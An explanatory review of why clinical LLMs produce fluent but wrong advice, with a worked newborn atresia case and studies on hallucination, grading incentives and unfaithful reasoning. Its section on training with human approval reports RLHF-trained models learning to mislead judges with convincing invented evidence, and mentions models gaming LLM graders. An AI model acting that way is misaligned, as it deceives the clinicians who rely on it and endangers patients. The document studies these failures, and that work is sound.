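# Plausible but incorrect outputs from clinical decision-support models, and why fluency hides errors

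## What clinical decision-support models write and how it can be wrong

Clinical decision support is software that gives a clinician advice about a particular patient, such as which diagnosis to consider, which test to order, or which treatment to start. The earliest systems date from the 1970s and followed fixed rules. In the 2020s clinicians also began to consult large language models (LLMs), which learn to predict text and write their advice as free prose. Some of this advice is plausible but incorrect. An LLM can name the wrong disease or recommend the wrong drug in a paragraph that reads like sound medical advice, with little in the text to prompt a busy reader to check it.

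### Alerts and written advice

A rule-based system applies conditions that people wrote in advance. If the chart lists a penicillin allergy and a doctor orders amoxicillin, an alert appears. The alert may appear wrongly if the allergy entry is out of date, or fail to appear if a nurse typed the allergy into a free-text note that the rule does not search. Either way, someone who suspects a fault can trace the rule and find the condition that failed. *MDEF-AI* (Karraz and Shahin, 2026), a conceptual paper on evaluating clinical AI, contrasts this traceable logic with AI systems, whose recommendations come from statistical patterns that are often hard to interpret.

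A missing alert is harder to notice than a false one. Karraz and Shahin argue that clinicians take silence as reassurance. In their hypothetical example, an AI system detects 95% of lung nodules on chest X-rays. When it reports nothing, the radiologist looks less carefully, and a nodule the system missed is recorded as the radiologist's oversight. They distinguish this from automation bias, the tendency to accept automated advice despite evidence against it, because the system has given no advice to accept. They did not test this hypothesis in an experiment. An alert system's error is at least a single event, either a wrong flag or a missing one.

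An LLM's advice can fail at several points. A typical answer summarises the patient's case, lists possible diagnoses, argues for one and proposes a plan. One clause may be wrong while the rest is sound, and the sound parts give the reader a reason to trust the wrong one.

A model can also give different advice when asked the same question again. In a 2025 study summarised by Penn LDI, a health-policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, Susan Landon and colleagues gave six models four short hospital scenarios, five times each. The models disagreed with one another, as doctors might, but they also often changed their own recommendations when the prompt was identical. The scenarios had no single correct answer, so the inconsistency does not measure how often the models were wrong, but it does show that an LLM cannot be relied on to return the same answer every time, as a calculator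 can.

Clinicians consult both general-purpose chatbots and LLM products made for medicine. The medical products include OpenEvidence, which answers clinical questions from the biomedical literature, and UpToDate Expert AI, which is part of a long-established reference work. In *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks*, Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) tested both products against GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, all models from the second half of 2025. They did so because independent evaluators had rarely examined the medical products.

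Use of these products has grown quickly. OpenEvidence had 703,265 active US clinicians in June 2026, up from 355 in January 2024, according to Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine*. Clinical decisions accounted for 51.9% of physicians' queries, and diagnosis for 13.9%. The company supplied the data and employs three of the study's co-authors, as TechTarget's *AI-based clinical intelligence is all the rage. But who is using it?* notes, though it did not fund the work. The American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), which does not depend on the company, found that 17% of US physicians used AI of any kind to assist diagnosis and 39% used it to summarise research and standards of care.

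### Fluency, coherence, accuracy, hallucination, faithfulness

These five terms describe different properties of a piece of advice, so checking one does not check the others. Fluency is how easily the text reads, which depends on its grammar, order, register and professional vocabulary. Coherence is how well its statements fit together, whether or not they are true. Accuracy is whether the clinical content is right, which for a diagnosis means whether the patient has the disease. A hallucination is content that the model invents, or that neither its input nor the medical evidence supports. Faithfulness is whether an explanation reflects what determined the model's answer.

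Fluency, coherence, accuracy and faithful explanation do not always occur together. A scrawled "K 6.8, ECG changes, Ca gluconate now" is barely fluent but is sound emergency advice for a dangerously high potassium level. A polished paragraph that first calls the potassium high and then prescribes a potassium supplement is fluent but incoherent. If the laboratory mixed up two patients' samples, a paragraph can be fluent, coherent and free of invented facts but still be wrong about the patient. A model may also reach an accurate diagnosis because the referral letter already contained it, then give an unfaithful explanation that attributes the diagnosis to the X-ray.

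A hallucination in a model's response does not necessarily mean that the diagnosis is wrong. *Multiple large language models versus experienced physicians in diagnosing challenging cases* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested seven LLMs from 2023 and 2024 on 67 hard cases with stomach and bowel symptoms, four times each. Of the 1,876 responses, 685 contained hallucinations, often invented details that supported the diagnosis. Models that hallucinated more also tended to be less accurate (a correlation of −0.458). Within any one model's responses, however, hallucinations were almost unrelated to whether the diagnosis was wrong. The phi coefficient, which is 0 when two yes-or-no properties are unrelated and 1 when they always occur together, ranged from 0 to 0.128 and was statistically significant only for GPT-3.5 Turbo. An invented detail is therefore a fault in the support for a diagnosis,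 but checking for such details is not a reliable way to tell whether the diagnosis is correct.

Fluency and coherence are harder to measure separately. In *CLExEval* (Ajmal M., Roy and colleagues, 2026), a study of how LLMs reason about rare diseases, experts gave one mark for communication, which covered clarity, structural coherence and professional presentation, and another for the precision of the diagnosis. These marks separate good writing from right answers, but they don't distinguish text whose statements fit together from text that merely reads well.

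People tend to confuse the claim that a model's writing quality falls less than its accuracy on harder cases with the claim that its wrong outputs read as more coherent than its right ones. Researchers have some evidence for the first claim but have done far less to test the second, and evidence for one is not evidence for the other. If a model wrote equally well on every case, its wrong answers would read as well as its right ones, but no better.

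### What it takes to notice an error

Errors in written advice differ in how a reader could find them out, and for a clinician this matters more than what caused them.

An invented fact is, in principle, the easiest error to detect. When the output includes a trial, a guideline or a test result, the reader can look for it in the source. If it is not there, it was invented. Checking takes time because any factual clause could be invented.

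Checking each sentence of a model's advice won't reveal a finding it left out, because every sentence may be true. Suppose a patient has a rash, a fever and a new heart murmur, and the advice explains the rash and the fever but not the murmur. Only a reader who knows about the murmur and knows that it matters can notice the omission. The same is true of a disease missing from the list of possible diagnoses.

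A model can include a clue from the chart but misread it, for example by treating a normal value as abnormal or by placing a symptom before the drug that caused it. The sentence reads well on its own, so the reader has to check it against the chart to find the error.

A model can also list correct findings and reasonable candidate diagnoses, then give a final answer that does not follow from them. Ajmal M. and colleagues use the term "reasoning-to-output mismatch" for a related pattern, in which the correct diagnosis appears in the written reasoning but not in the final answer. Checking the facts will not reveal this error, because the facts are correct. The reader has to redo the reasoning, which is most of the work the software was supposed to save.

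Yang and colleagues sorted 928 wrong responses by cause. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the most accurate of their models, 54.7% of errors came from misreading a key clue and 39.1% from ignoring one. GPT-4o more often ignored a key clue (72.9%) than misread one (18.8%). Gaps in medical knowledge accounted for none of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's errors and 4.2% of GPT-4o's. When five of the physicians in the study reviewed their own mistakes, they attributed 64.3% to not knowing enough. The comparison is loose because the physicians were judging themselves, and newer models have since replaced all of these. But it suggests that a clinician who checks only whether a response's general medical claims are correct will miss most errors. To find errors in how a model handled the particular patient's findings, the clinician has to compare the response with the chart.

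### A worked example: the newborn with a blocked stomach

Food leaves the stomach through a narrow outlet, the pylorus, and enters the duodenum, the first part of the small bowel. Atresia means that a passage is closed or missing from birth. Pyloric atresia blocks the stomach's outlet, while duodenal atresia blocks the duodenum itself. Both cause vomiting in newborns and require surgery. Pyloric atresia is much rarer, occurring in about 1 in 100,000 live births according to the case report *Closed duodenal loop syndrome in newborns*.

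Two signs help distinguish a closed pylorus from duodenal atresia. *Delayed Presentation of Duodenal Atresia in a Male With Trisomy 21* explains that bile enters the duodenum partway along, so vomit contains bile if the block is past that opening but not if it is before it. The other sign is where swallowed air appears on an X-ray. With a closed pylorus, the air stays in the stomach and shows as a single bubble. With duodenal atresia, it fills the stomach and upper duodenum, producing the "double bubble" that *Biliary Tract Abnormalities as a Cause of Distal Bowel Gas* describes as the hallmark of the condition.

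In *Pyloric atresia*, Sagna, Ndoye and colleagues (2017) describe a five-day-old boy in Senegal who had vomited without bile since birth. His first X-ray showed a single bubble with no gas beyond it, but a second, two days later, showed a double bubble. The surgeons considered both pyloric and duodenal atresia. They opened his abdomen and found type C pyloric atresia, in which a gap separates the stomach from the duodenum. They joined the two, and a year later the child was well. They thought the second bubble probably came from the shape of the swollen stomach.

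Ajmal M. and colleagues removed the name of the diagnosis from this case and gave it to two small models from 2024, the medical model HuatuoGPT-o1-8B and the general-purpose model GPT-4o-mini. Both answered duodenal atresia. Together, their outputs contain every type of error described above.

| In the output | In the published case | What would reveal the error |
|---|---|---|
| HuatuoGPT-o1-8B: the surgeons saw an "apple-core sign" and a block in the third portion of the duodenum | A gap between stomach and duodenum; no apple-core sign | Checking the operation note |
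| GPT-4o-mini: five candidate diagnoses, none of them pyloric atresia | The surgeons considered pyloric atresia before operating | Knowing that the condition exists |
| GPT-4o-mini: a "distended abdomen" | A "plat abdomen" (*plat* is French for flat) | Returning to the chart |
| HuatuoGPT-o1-8B: both atresias are plausible, then a verdict for duodenal atresia | Vomit without bile, a single bubble first, a join between stomach and duodenum | Redoing the reasoning |

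HuatuoGPT-o1-8B's output comes close to the right answer and even contains the words "pyloric atresia", but it contradicts itself. It opens by correctly inferring from the bile-free vomit that the block lies before the point where bile enters. Several paragraphs later, it places the block in the third portion of the duodenum, which is past that point. The prose is fluent and looks coherent throughout, and a reader needs some anatomy to notice the contradiction. Another clue is the operation, which the output correctly describes as joining the duodenum to the stomach. That repair suits a gap at the stomach's outlet. For a block within the duodenum, surgeons commonly join duodenum to duodenum, as they did in *Multiple associated anomalies in a single patient of duodenal atresia*.

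Both outputs refer to the surgical findings, so the text that the models received evidently covered the operation. If the researchers removed only the name of the diagnosis, as they describe, that text still mentioned the gap between stomach and duodenum. The surgeons' own uncertainty before they operated would then not excuse the models' error. The published report also says that another hospital had referred the baby for suspected duodenal atresia, which neither output mentions. If that line stayed in, the models may have taken their answer from it, and their explanations about bubbles and vomit would then be unfaithful to how they reached the answer, as well as wrong. Nobody can tell from the text alone whether this happened.

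Human experts gave HuatuoGPT-o1-8B's answer a diagnostic score of 0.00, while automated graders, which were LLMs given the correct diagnosis, gave it 1.00. Ajmal M. and colleagues attribute the difference to how confident and coherent the reasoning looks. They may be right, but a single case can't distinguish their explanation from another one. The reasoning includes the correct diagnosis as one of two plausible candidates, so a grader that matched words without following the argument to its end would also have marked the answer correct.

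## How a model produces a wrong answer that reads well

HuatuoGPT-o1-8B gave the newborn in Senegal the wrong diagnosis in correct grammar and surgical vocabulary. Explanations of how an LLM can do this range from the text it learns from to the reasoning it writes for each case. Researchers have tested that reasoning on clinical questions, but their accounts of training and grading rest mostly on mathematics and on general-purpose models, so applying them to medicine is an inference.

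### Common phrasing, rare facts

In pretraining, an LLM learns to predict the next word across a vast collection of text. Phrases like "the patient presented with" appear in many case reports, whatever the disease, so the model has many examples to learn from of how a case discussion sounds. The details of a rare case may appear in only one report.

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) contrasts spelling with pets' birthdays. Large models seldom misspell a word or leave a bracket open, because spelling and brackets follow consistent patterns. Birthdays don't, so no program could learn to tell a pet's date of birth from its photograph, however long it trained on millions of photographs labelled with the dates.

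The mathematics behind this comes from Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. They compare writing true statements with an easier job, sorting statements into valid and invalid. Any model that writes can also sort, if one treats as valid whatever it gives a high enough probability. A model that sorts badly must therefore also write badly, and they prove a lower limit:

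writing error rate ≥ 2 × sorting error rate − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V|/|E| is the number of valid statements divided by the number of plausible wrong ones. It is tiny for a birthday, which has 364 wrong dates. The last term, δ, measures how far the model's probabilities differ from actual frequencies, and pretraining tends to keep it small. If a model misclassified 30% of statements and the other two terms were negligible, at least 60% of what it wrote would be wrong.

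Kalai and colleagues derive a more concrete limit for facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a model that has only been pretrained should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The reasoning goes back to Alan Turing, who estimated the chance of seeing something new from the share of things seen only once so far.

Kalai and colleagues point out that a program could avoid hallucination entirely by answering from a fixed database and otherwise replying "I don't know". *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites a seemingly contradictory proof by Xu and colleagues (2024) that no LLM can be free of hallucination on every input. Much of the conflict comes from how the two groups define hallucination. Xu and colleagues count any mismatch with the true answer, which seems to include a refusal to answer, while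 Kalai and colleagues count only false statements.

The argument applies to only some medical facts. The title of a trial, or the dose that one team gave to three patients, is like a birthday in that it cannot be inferred from other facts. The signs of a rare disease are different, because they follow from anatomy and physiology. Rarity alone does not explain why HuatuoGPT-o1-8B contradicted itself about the newborn, and Yang and colleagues traced almost none of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's and GPT-4o's errors to gaps in knowledge.

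The theory fits invented citations and details better than it fits wrong diagnoses, and no one in the work described here has checked it against a count of medical facts in training text. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a talk on the paper he co-wrote, Vempala calls the work "entirely theoretical".

### Grading that rewards a guess

Later training could teach a model to admit what it does not know, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual way of grading discourages this. Most tests give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". Any guess with some chance of being right therefore scores higher on average than "I don't know". For example, a guess with a 20% chance of being right earns an average of 0.2 points.

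Their remedy is to subtract points for errors and to state the penalty in the question. The test sets a confidence target, *t*, and takes away *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. For a guess with probability *p* of being right, the average score is

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

which is above zero only when *p* is greater than *t*. With *t* = 0.75 the penalty is 0.75/0.25, or 3 points, and a guess pays only if it is more than 75% likely to be right. (The 2025 paper prints this penalty as 2, which would put the threshold at two-thirds.)

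| Confidence target | Points lost for an error | Average score of a 20% guess | Average score of an 80% guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary grading) | 0 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 1 | −0.6 | 0.6 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −2.2 | 0.2 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −7.0 | −1.0 |

Kalai and colleagues examined ten benchmarks that developers widely use to compare models. Nine gave no credit for declining to answer. The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit, but an admission of ignorance could still score lower than a fair answer that contained a hallucination. Accuracy on medical exam questions has the same flaw, because declining to answer counts the same as answering incorrectly.

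OpenAI reports results for two of its 2025 models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, answered 24% correctly and 75% wrongly, and declined 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly, and declined 52%. Models with similar accuracy can therefore give users very different numbers of wrong answers. If each correct answer earned 1 point and each error lost 3, o4-mini would score −201 per 100 questions and gpt-5-thinking-mini would score −56. The models differ in more than how often they guess, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of grading.

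Search tools do not remove the incentive to guess, because a guess still scores better than a blank when a search finds nothing useful. This has some bearing on clinical products that answer from the literature. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, published in *Nature*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) again blame accuracy-based tests for unwarranted guessing. They now call tests with stated penalties "open rubric" evaluations. For a clinical version, someone would need to decide how many points to deduct for a missed heart attack compared with an unnecessary referral. The 2025 paper treats penalties matched to real harm as impractical, because they vary with the problem and the user, and accepts explicit penalties instead, even if they are somewhat arbitrary.

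### Training on what people approve

Developers also train LLMs on human judgements through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate or compare answers, a second model learns to predict their judgements, and developers train the LLM to score well on those predictions. If raters mistake confidence for quality, the LLM learns to sound confident. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) describes this preference for confident, fluent answers over hedged ones, though it relies on earlier work for the claim.

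Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) ran the most direct experiment, reported in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. The paper also cites earlier findings that people approve flawed answers that are worded assertively. The researchers trained two models that were small for the time, Llama-2-7B to answer questions about long passages and Deepseek-Coder-7B to write programs. Thirty-five readers recruited online had three minutes to judge each answer about a passage, and ten students had ten minutes to judge each program. Neither group was told whether an output came from before or after RLHF.

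Approval rose by 6.0 to 9.4 percentage points on the passages, depending on which human judgements guided the training, and by 14.3 points on the programs. Correctness barely changed. On questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, the share of wrong answers that judges accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1% in one passage experiment, from 46.7% to 70.2% in the other, and from 29.6% to 47.9% for programs. The judges spent about as long on the later outputs as on the earlier ones, so they had not become lazier.

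Wen and colleagues compared a model's wrong answers before and after RLHF. Before RLHF, an answer might begin with arguments for option A and end with arguments for option B, and readers noticed. After RLHF, the arguments for wrong options were more coherent, and the invented evidence was more relevant and convincing. Because the comparison was between wrong answers, it does not show that wrong answers read as more coherent than right ones.

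Their judges were also not clinicians, and the passages were not patient records. A doctor who knows the subject might resist a fluent argument that persuades a general reader, but might not if they have only three minutes to read it.

The models are now outdated, but the choice of reward has proved to matter. When Wen and colleagues trained on actual correctness instead of predicted approval, the models improved at the task and misled people far less often. Some developers of medical models have since used a similar approach. In *CURE-MED*, Onyame, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a general model from 2024, on worked medical reasoning. They then rewarded answers that another LLM, GPT-4.1, judged equivalent to a reference answer. Accuracy on their medical questions, in 13 languages, rose from 29.56% to 54.35%. The reward was only one part of the training, so the whole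 gain cannot be attributed to it, and the finished model still got nearly half the questions wrong.

Using an LLM as the judge also brings back some of the original problem, because a model trained against graders like those that passed HuatuoGPT-o1-8B's incorrect diagnosis of atresia could learn to get passing grades without getting the diagnosis right.

Onyame and colleagues give a Spanish-language example of a fluent medical error that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct made before they trained it further. A patient has had a blocked nose and a mild cough for two days, with no fever or trouble breathing. The expected answer was a mild viral cold. The model reasoned that the absence of fever might mean the illness was not viral, and suggested an early lung infection. The sentences are well formed, but the inference is wrong, because the absence of fever and breathlessness makes a lung infection less likely.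 The example does not show which stage of training caused the error.

### Reasons that did not decide the answer

An LLM's explanation can also be unfaithful. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi, 2026) tested this in six models with 150 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. The models were GPT-4o-mini (2024), OpenBioLLM-8B (2024), GLM-4.7-Flash, MedGemma-27B, a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, and MiniMax-M2.5 (2026). Each model wrote out its reasoning, labelled some clinical concepts as decisive, and picked one of five options.

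The researchers then deleted the explicit mention of one cited concept from the question and asked the model again. They counted the concept as a cause of the original answer if the answer changed, and as cited but unused if it stayed the same. A model's causal faithfulness score on a question is the share of its cited concepts whose deletion changed the answer.

In their worked example, a newborn girl has a small jaw, a cleft palate and a single great vessel leaving the heart. GPT-4o-mini diagnosed DiGeorge syndrome, a chromosome disorder, and chose the matching option, low parathyroid hormone. Deleting the jaw and palate findings did not change the answer, but deleting the heart defect changed it to the "double bubble" sign. Three of the five cited concepts passed the test, for a score of 0.60.

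Across all questions and models, only 23.3% of cited concepts passed. Correct answers had a lower average faithfulness score (0.212) than incorrect ones (0.398). Correct answers scored lower in all six models, although the difference was not statistically significant for OpenBioLLM-8B. Bolla and colleagues suggest that models reach many right answers by shortcuts and add plausible clinical reasons afterwards, like a student who has memorised that an old person with sudden confusion usually has delirium.

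At least two more ordinary explanations could produce much of the same pattern. One is that an easy case often contains several clues to the same disease. If one clue is deleted, the model can still reach the right answer from the rest, so a clue it used is counted as unused. Bolla and colleagues acknowledge that leftover clues can distort the score. This distortion would lower scores most on easy questions, which models also tend to get right.

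The other possibility is that the answers changed by chance. The study does not describe rerunning the unedited question to see how often the answer changes anyway. If a model gives one answer in 83% of runs and a second answer in the rest, two runs will disagree about 28% of the time even with nothing deleted. GLM-4.7-Flash gave its usual answer in 83% of runs on average, and its average faithfulness score was 0.28. The match is loose, since consistency varies between questions and the deletion runs may have used different settings. Still, when a model is uncertain, its answers vary more and are wrong more often, so chance would raise the scores of wrong answers in particular.

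The worked example adds to the doubt. The study counts the deletion of DiGeorge syndrome as having changed the answer, but GPT-4o-mini inferred the syndrome itself. The case as printed never mentions it, so it is unclear what was deleted.

Only 23.3% of concepts passed, which is good grounds for checking a model's list of reasons before trusting it. The gap between right and wrong answers still needs to be retested with a control for chance. The questions also came from exams, and real clinical notes are longer and messier.

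Checking one model against another did not solve the problem. Pairs of models chose the same answer 81.2% of the time, but of all the concepts that either model in a pair cited, they shared only 8.8% on average. MiniMax-M2.5 and MedGemma-27B agreed on 94% of answers and shared 9.3% of concepts. Bolla and colleagues conclude that two models can agree without supporting each other's reasoning. That warning is sensible, although labelling may explain some of the low overlap. When the same model was asked the same question ten times, it shared only 3% to 14% of its concepts from one run to the next, while the overall wording of its reasoning stayed fairly similar. If "heart defect" and "cardiac anomaly" counted as different concepts, both overlap figures would understate how much the reasons had in common.

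### Errors along a chain of reasoning

A model can write out step-by-step reasoning, called a chain of thought, before or alongside its answer, and it can make an error at any step. If a diagnosis takes ten steps and each has an independent 97% chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right is 0.97^10, or about 74%.

Real steps are not independent, because the model uses the earlier steps when it writes each new one. A potassium level misread in the second step can affect the treatment recommended in the eighth. Errors therefore cluster in the same answers, so more answers contain none at the same average error rate. In the most extreme case, where either every step is wrong or none is, 97% of answers would be entirely correct. But the wrong answers become harder to catch, because their later steps agree with the early mistake, and that agreement is part of what makes the text coherent.

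A model can make a mistake in its reasoning and still reach the right diagnosis, because the diagnosis may not depend on the mistaken step. Sound reasoning doesn't guarantee a correct diagnosis either, since models sometimes give a final answer that doesn't match their reasoning.

Self-correction can make a model's reasoning more accurate. Suppose, for illustration, that a model gets each step right 97% of the time. If it corrected half of its errors before moving on, each step would be right 98.5% of the time, and all ten steps in a ten-step answer would be right about 86% of the time. But a model that rechecks its work can also replace correct steps with wrong ones, and doing so for just over 1.5% of the correct steps would cancel the gain. Whether rechecking helps therefore depends on how well the model can distinguish correct steps from incorrect ones.

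Outside medicine, writing out the steps can help a model answer correctly. In ten trials reported by Kalai and colleagues, DeepSeek-V3 answered "2" or "3" when asked how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length before answering, spelled out the word letter by letter and correctly counted one D.

Results on clinical text are less encouraging. In *Why Chain of Thought Fails in Clinical Text Understanding*, Wu, Xie and colleagues (2025) tested 95 models on 87 tasks drawn from health records, case reports and online consultations in nine languages. They prompted each model once for the answer alone and once for step-by-step reasoning followed by the answer. With the reasoning, 82 of the 95 models scored lower. The strongest models lost only a little, and weaker ones generally lost more. Gemini 2.5 Flash dropped 1.6 points from 44.8, and GPT-4o dropped 3.5 from 44.2. The other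 13 models improved, by at most 2.2 points.

Many of the tasks involved extracting or classifying information, and the output was scored strictly, so a lower score does not always mean a worse diagnosis. The test is also less informative about models trained to reason before answering, such as DeepSeek-R1, because asking for only the answer may not stop that reasoning. All 95 models date from 2025 or earlier.

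Wu and colleagues grouped the answers of four models by the length of their reasoning. For GPT-4o, the relative loss grew from roughly 5% to 15% as the reasoning got longer. Harder cases lead to longer reasoning, but the loss on the same cases was much smaller when the models answered directly, so difficulty alone is an unlikely explanation. The researchers take this as a sign that errors accumulate. But they did not trace individual mistakes from step to step, and longer reasoning could also do harm by drifting from the patient's record. Their results partly support this second explanation, since the loss was smaller when the reasoning covered more of the clinical concepts in the patient's text.

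The reasoning behind wrong answers contained more numbers, units and abbreviations, such as "plt" for platelet count, than the reasoning behind correct ones. In a separate check on three hospital-record tasks, an LLM judge found hallucinations in 7.7% of GPT-4o's reasoning and 25.4% of Llama 3.3 70B's. A clinical expert who reviewed a sample confirmed nearly all the errors the judge flagged, and noticed that some models treated a condition from the patient's past as a current one.

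## What happens to coherence and accuracy when cases get harder

Clinicians could treat clumsy prose as a warning if a model's writing got worse whenever its clinical content did. Two research groups have scored both clinical content and presentation as cases changed, and both concluded that presentation can stay good when clinical quality declines. One group studied spine surgery, and its published scoring scheme does not support that conclusion. The other study, CLExEval, has better evidence, although it comes from two small models and an unusual kind of difficulty. Neither group directly compared the coherence of right and wrong answers. The best available evidence on that comes from scattered other studies, most of them on early versions of ChatGPT.

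### Spine surgery in two rounds

In *Diagnosing Hallucination Risk in AI Surgical Decision-Support*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested six models on 30 cases from patients admitted to the University of Hong Kong-Shenzhen Hospital between March 2024 and March 2025. There were eleven cases of spinal deformity, ten of degenerative disease, and three each of trauma, infection and tumour. The cases were in Chinese and included written scan reports but no images. The models were DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1, and two versions each of Grok 3 beta and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with and without extended reasoning. All six date from late 2024 or early 2025, and newer models have since replaced them.

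Each case had two rounds. In the first, the model received the patient's complaint, history and examination findings, and had to rank the possible diagnoses and propose tests. In the second, it also received the laboratory and imaging reports, and had to update the diagnosis and plan treatment, including the surgical approach and the level of the spine. Three spine surgeons graded the answers and agreed closely, with an average correlation of 0.90.

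DeepSeek-R1 did best overall, with 86.03 points out of 100. Between the rounds, its score for recommendations fell by 7.4%, to 81.0%. Its other scores rose, by 2.0% for rationality (to 98.1%), 1.7% for readability and 4.7% for diagnosis. Chen and colleagues infer that this combination may produce "deceptively coherent but clinically unsound outputs", which they call "rational hallucinations". A surgeon might not notice that a well-argued plan was wrong.

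These scores are averages over 30 cases, so they do not show whether the best-argued answers and the worst recommendations concerned the same patients, though that could happen. A score of 81.0% also does not show how many plans were unsafe. Thirty slightly incomplete plans could produce it, and 24 perfect plans and six worthless ones would produce about the same score.

### What "rationality" measured

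Chen and colleagues' scoring scheme divides 100 points among five dimensions and lists the points for each item. A bigger problem is that they do not specify which items belong to which dimension. The table shows the allocation that best fits the descriptions and makes the points add up.

| Dimension | Scored in round one | Scored in round two |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis (20 points) | Clear diagnosis (10) | Accurate diagnosis, including its location (10) |
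| Recommendation (30) | Key examinations, in order of importance (20) | Treatment that suits the diagnosis and the patient (10) |
| Rationality (25) | At least three alternative diagnoses (5); justified examinations (10) | At least three alternatives, ranked (5); attention to risks and safer options (5) |
| Readability (10) | Clarity and conciseness (5) | Clarity and conciseness (5) |
| Use of current guidelines (15) | Nothing | Recent evidence (5); standard principles of treatment (10) |

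If this reading is right, the recommendation score mainly tested the choice of examinations in round one and the choice of treatment in round two. A trainee who scores 88% on ordering scans and 81% on choosing operations has not necessarily become worse at anything. The models' total scores also mostly fell in round two, which Chen and colleagues attribute to harder tasks and more demanding criteria. They warn against treating the decline as a loss of ability. The rise in the diagnosis score can be explained by the scan reports the models had by then, which included preliminary diagnoses.

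On the same reading, a model scores well on "rationality" if it considers enough diseases, justifies its tests and weighs the risks of treatment. These criteria measure completeness and safety, so an answer could meet all of them and still contradict itself.

The scheme includes a coherence item, worth 20 points, for answers that don't contradict themselves. But the surgeons scored it once for the whole case, so it cannot be part of a score that rose from one round to the next. It belongs to a separate 60-point block for reasoning, outside the 100. This allocation is an inference, since the paper's description of rationality also mentions "clinical reasoning logic", but the point totals suggest that textual consistency contributes little to the 98.1%.

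Readability is more relevant to this argument, and it rose slightly, by 1.7 points. The paper also reports that "RAG quality", its term for the use of current guidelines, rose from 87.6% to 89.3%. That label is probably a mistake, because the increase is the same as for readability and the published items score guidelines only in round two.

Comparing simple and complex cases is a fairer test because both groups involved the same tasks. A panel classed a case as simple if it had a single cause, typical symptoms and characteristic scans, and as complex if it had several causes, serious additional illness, a rare disease or atypical findings.

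| Score | Easy cases | Difficult cases |
|---|---|---|
| Best rationality | 97.6% (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) | 95.7% (DeepSeek-R1) |
| Best recommendation | 86.1% (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) | 87.1% (DeepSeek-R1) |
| DeepSeek-R1, readability | 89.0% | 87.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1, diagnosis | 72.9% | 71.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1, use of guidelines | 85.5% | 80.3% |

On difficult cases, the best rationality score fell and the best recommendation score rose, the opposite of the pattern between the rounds. The best scores come from different models, but DeepSeek-R1's recommendation score must also have risen by at least a point, because it was no higher than 86.1% on the easy cases. Its readability fell by 1.9 points and its diagnosis score by 1.8, so its writing and accuracy declined by about the same amount. Only the use of guidelines fell by much, and with only 30 cases, the smaller differences could easily be chance.

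### Rare cases with the clues removed

Ajmal M. and colleagues made cases harder by removing information. Clinicians ranked the clues in each of 40 rare cases, including the newborn with pyloric atresia, by how much they supported the correct diagnosis or excluded its main alternatives. They then wrote five versions of each case. The full case is the original account, and Level 0 omits only the name of the diagnosis. Level 1 also omits the strongest clue, and Level 2 removes or blurs the two strongest. Level 3, the vaguest, deletes or generalizes major clues such as the patient's age, the timing of events and disease-specific findings. For the newborn, Level 1 might omit the gap that the surgeons found between his stomach and duodenum, and Level 3 might not mention that he was five days old.

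GPT-4o-mini and HuatuoGPT-o1-8B each answered all 200 versions. Two raters from a panel of two licensed physicians and two senior interns marked each answer on seven qualities, for a total of 5,600 marks. The raters agreed well (an intraclass correlation of 0.802, where 1 is perfect).

GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell from 95.0% on the full cases to 32.5% at Level 3. Ajmal M. and colleagues report accuracy only for these two versions. The middle three rows of this table are calculated from the total number of failures and the share of wrong answers at each level whose reasoning mentioned the correct diagnosis. Only one set of whole numbers fits both.

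| Version | What the clinicians removed | GPT-4o-mini | HuatuoGPT-o1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full case | Nothing | 95.0% | 77.5% |
| Level 0 | The name of the diagnosis | 65.0% | 60.0% |
| Level 1 | The strongest clue as well | 62.5% | 47.5% |
| Level 2 | The two strongest clues | 30.0% | 42.5% |
| Level 3 | Most major clues | 32.5% | 22.5% |

Deleting the name of the disease therefore accounted for almost half of GPT-4o-mini's decline, 30 of 62.5 points. A model can repeat a diagnosis stated in the text without being able to diagnose, though HuatuoGPT-o1-8B failed to repeat it in nine of the 40 full cases. Level 0 is a better starting point for measuring diagnostic skill, and GPT-4o-mini's accuracy halved from there.

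GPT-4o-mini's writing held up much better than its diagnoses on the vaguest cases (Level 3), where it scored 0.881 out of 1 for communication and 0.453 for diagnostic precision. Ajmal M. and colleagues subtract the precision score from the communication score and call the result, here 0.428, the "illusion gap". Across all five versions, the model averaged 0.938 for communication and 0.713 for precision, a gap of 0.225. At Level 3, communication was therefore 0.057 below its average, while precision was 0.260 below.

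The growth of the gap is more informative than its size because the two marks use different scales, and a quarter-point for communication may not be worth as much as a quarter-point for diagnosis. A gap can also appear in a study that doesn't vary the difficulty. In *Development of a Human Evaluation Framework and Correlation with Automated Metrics*, reviewers gave ChatGPT's work on 186 hospital progress notes a median of 0.933 for reasoning but 0.667 for diagnoses.

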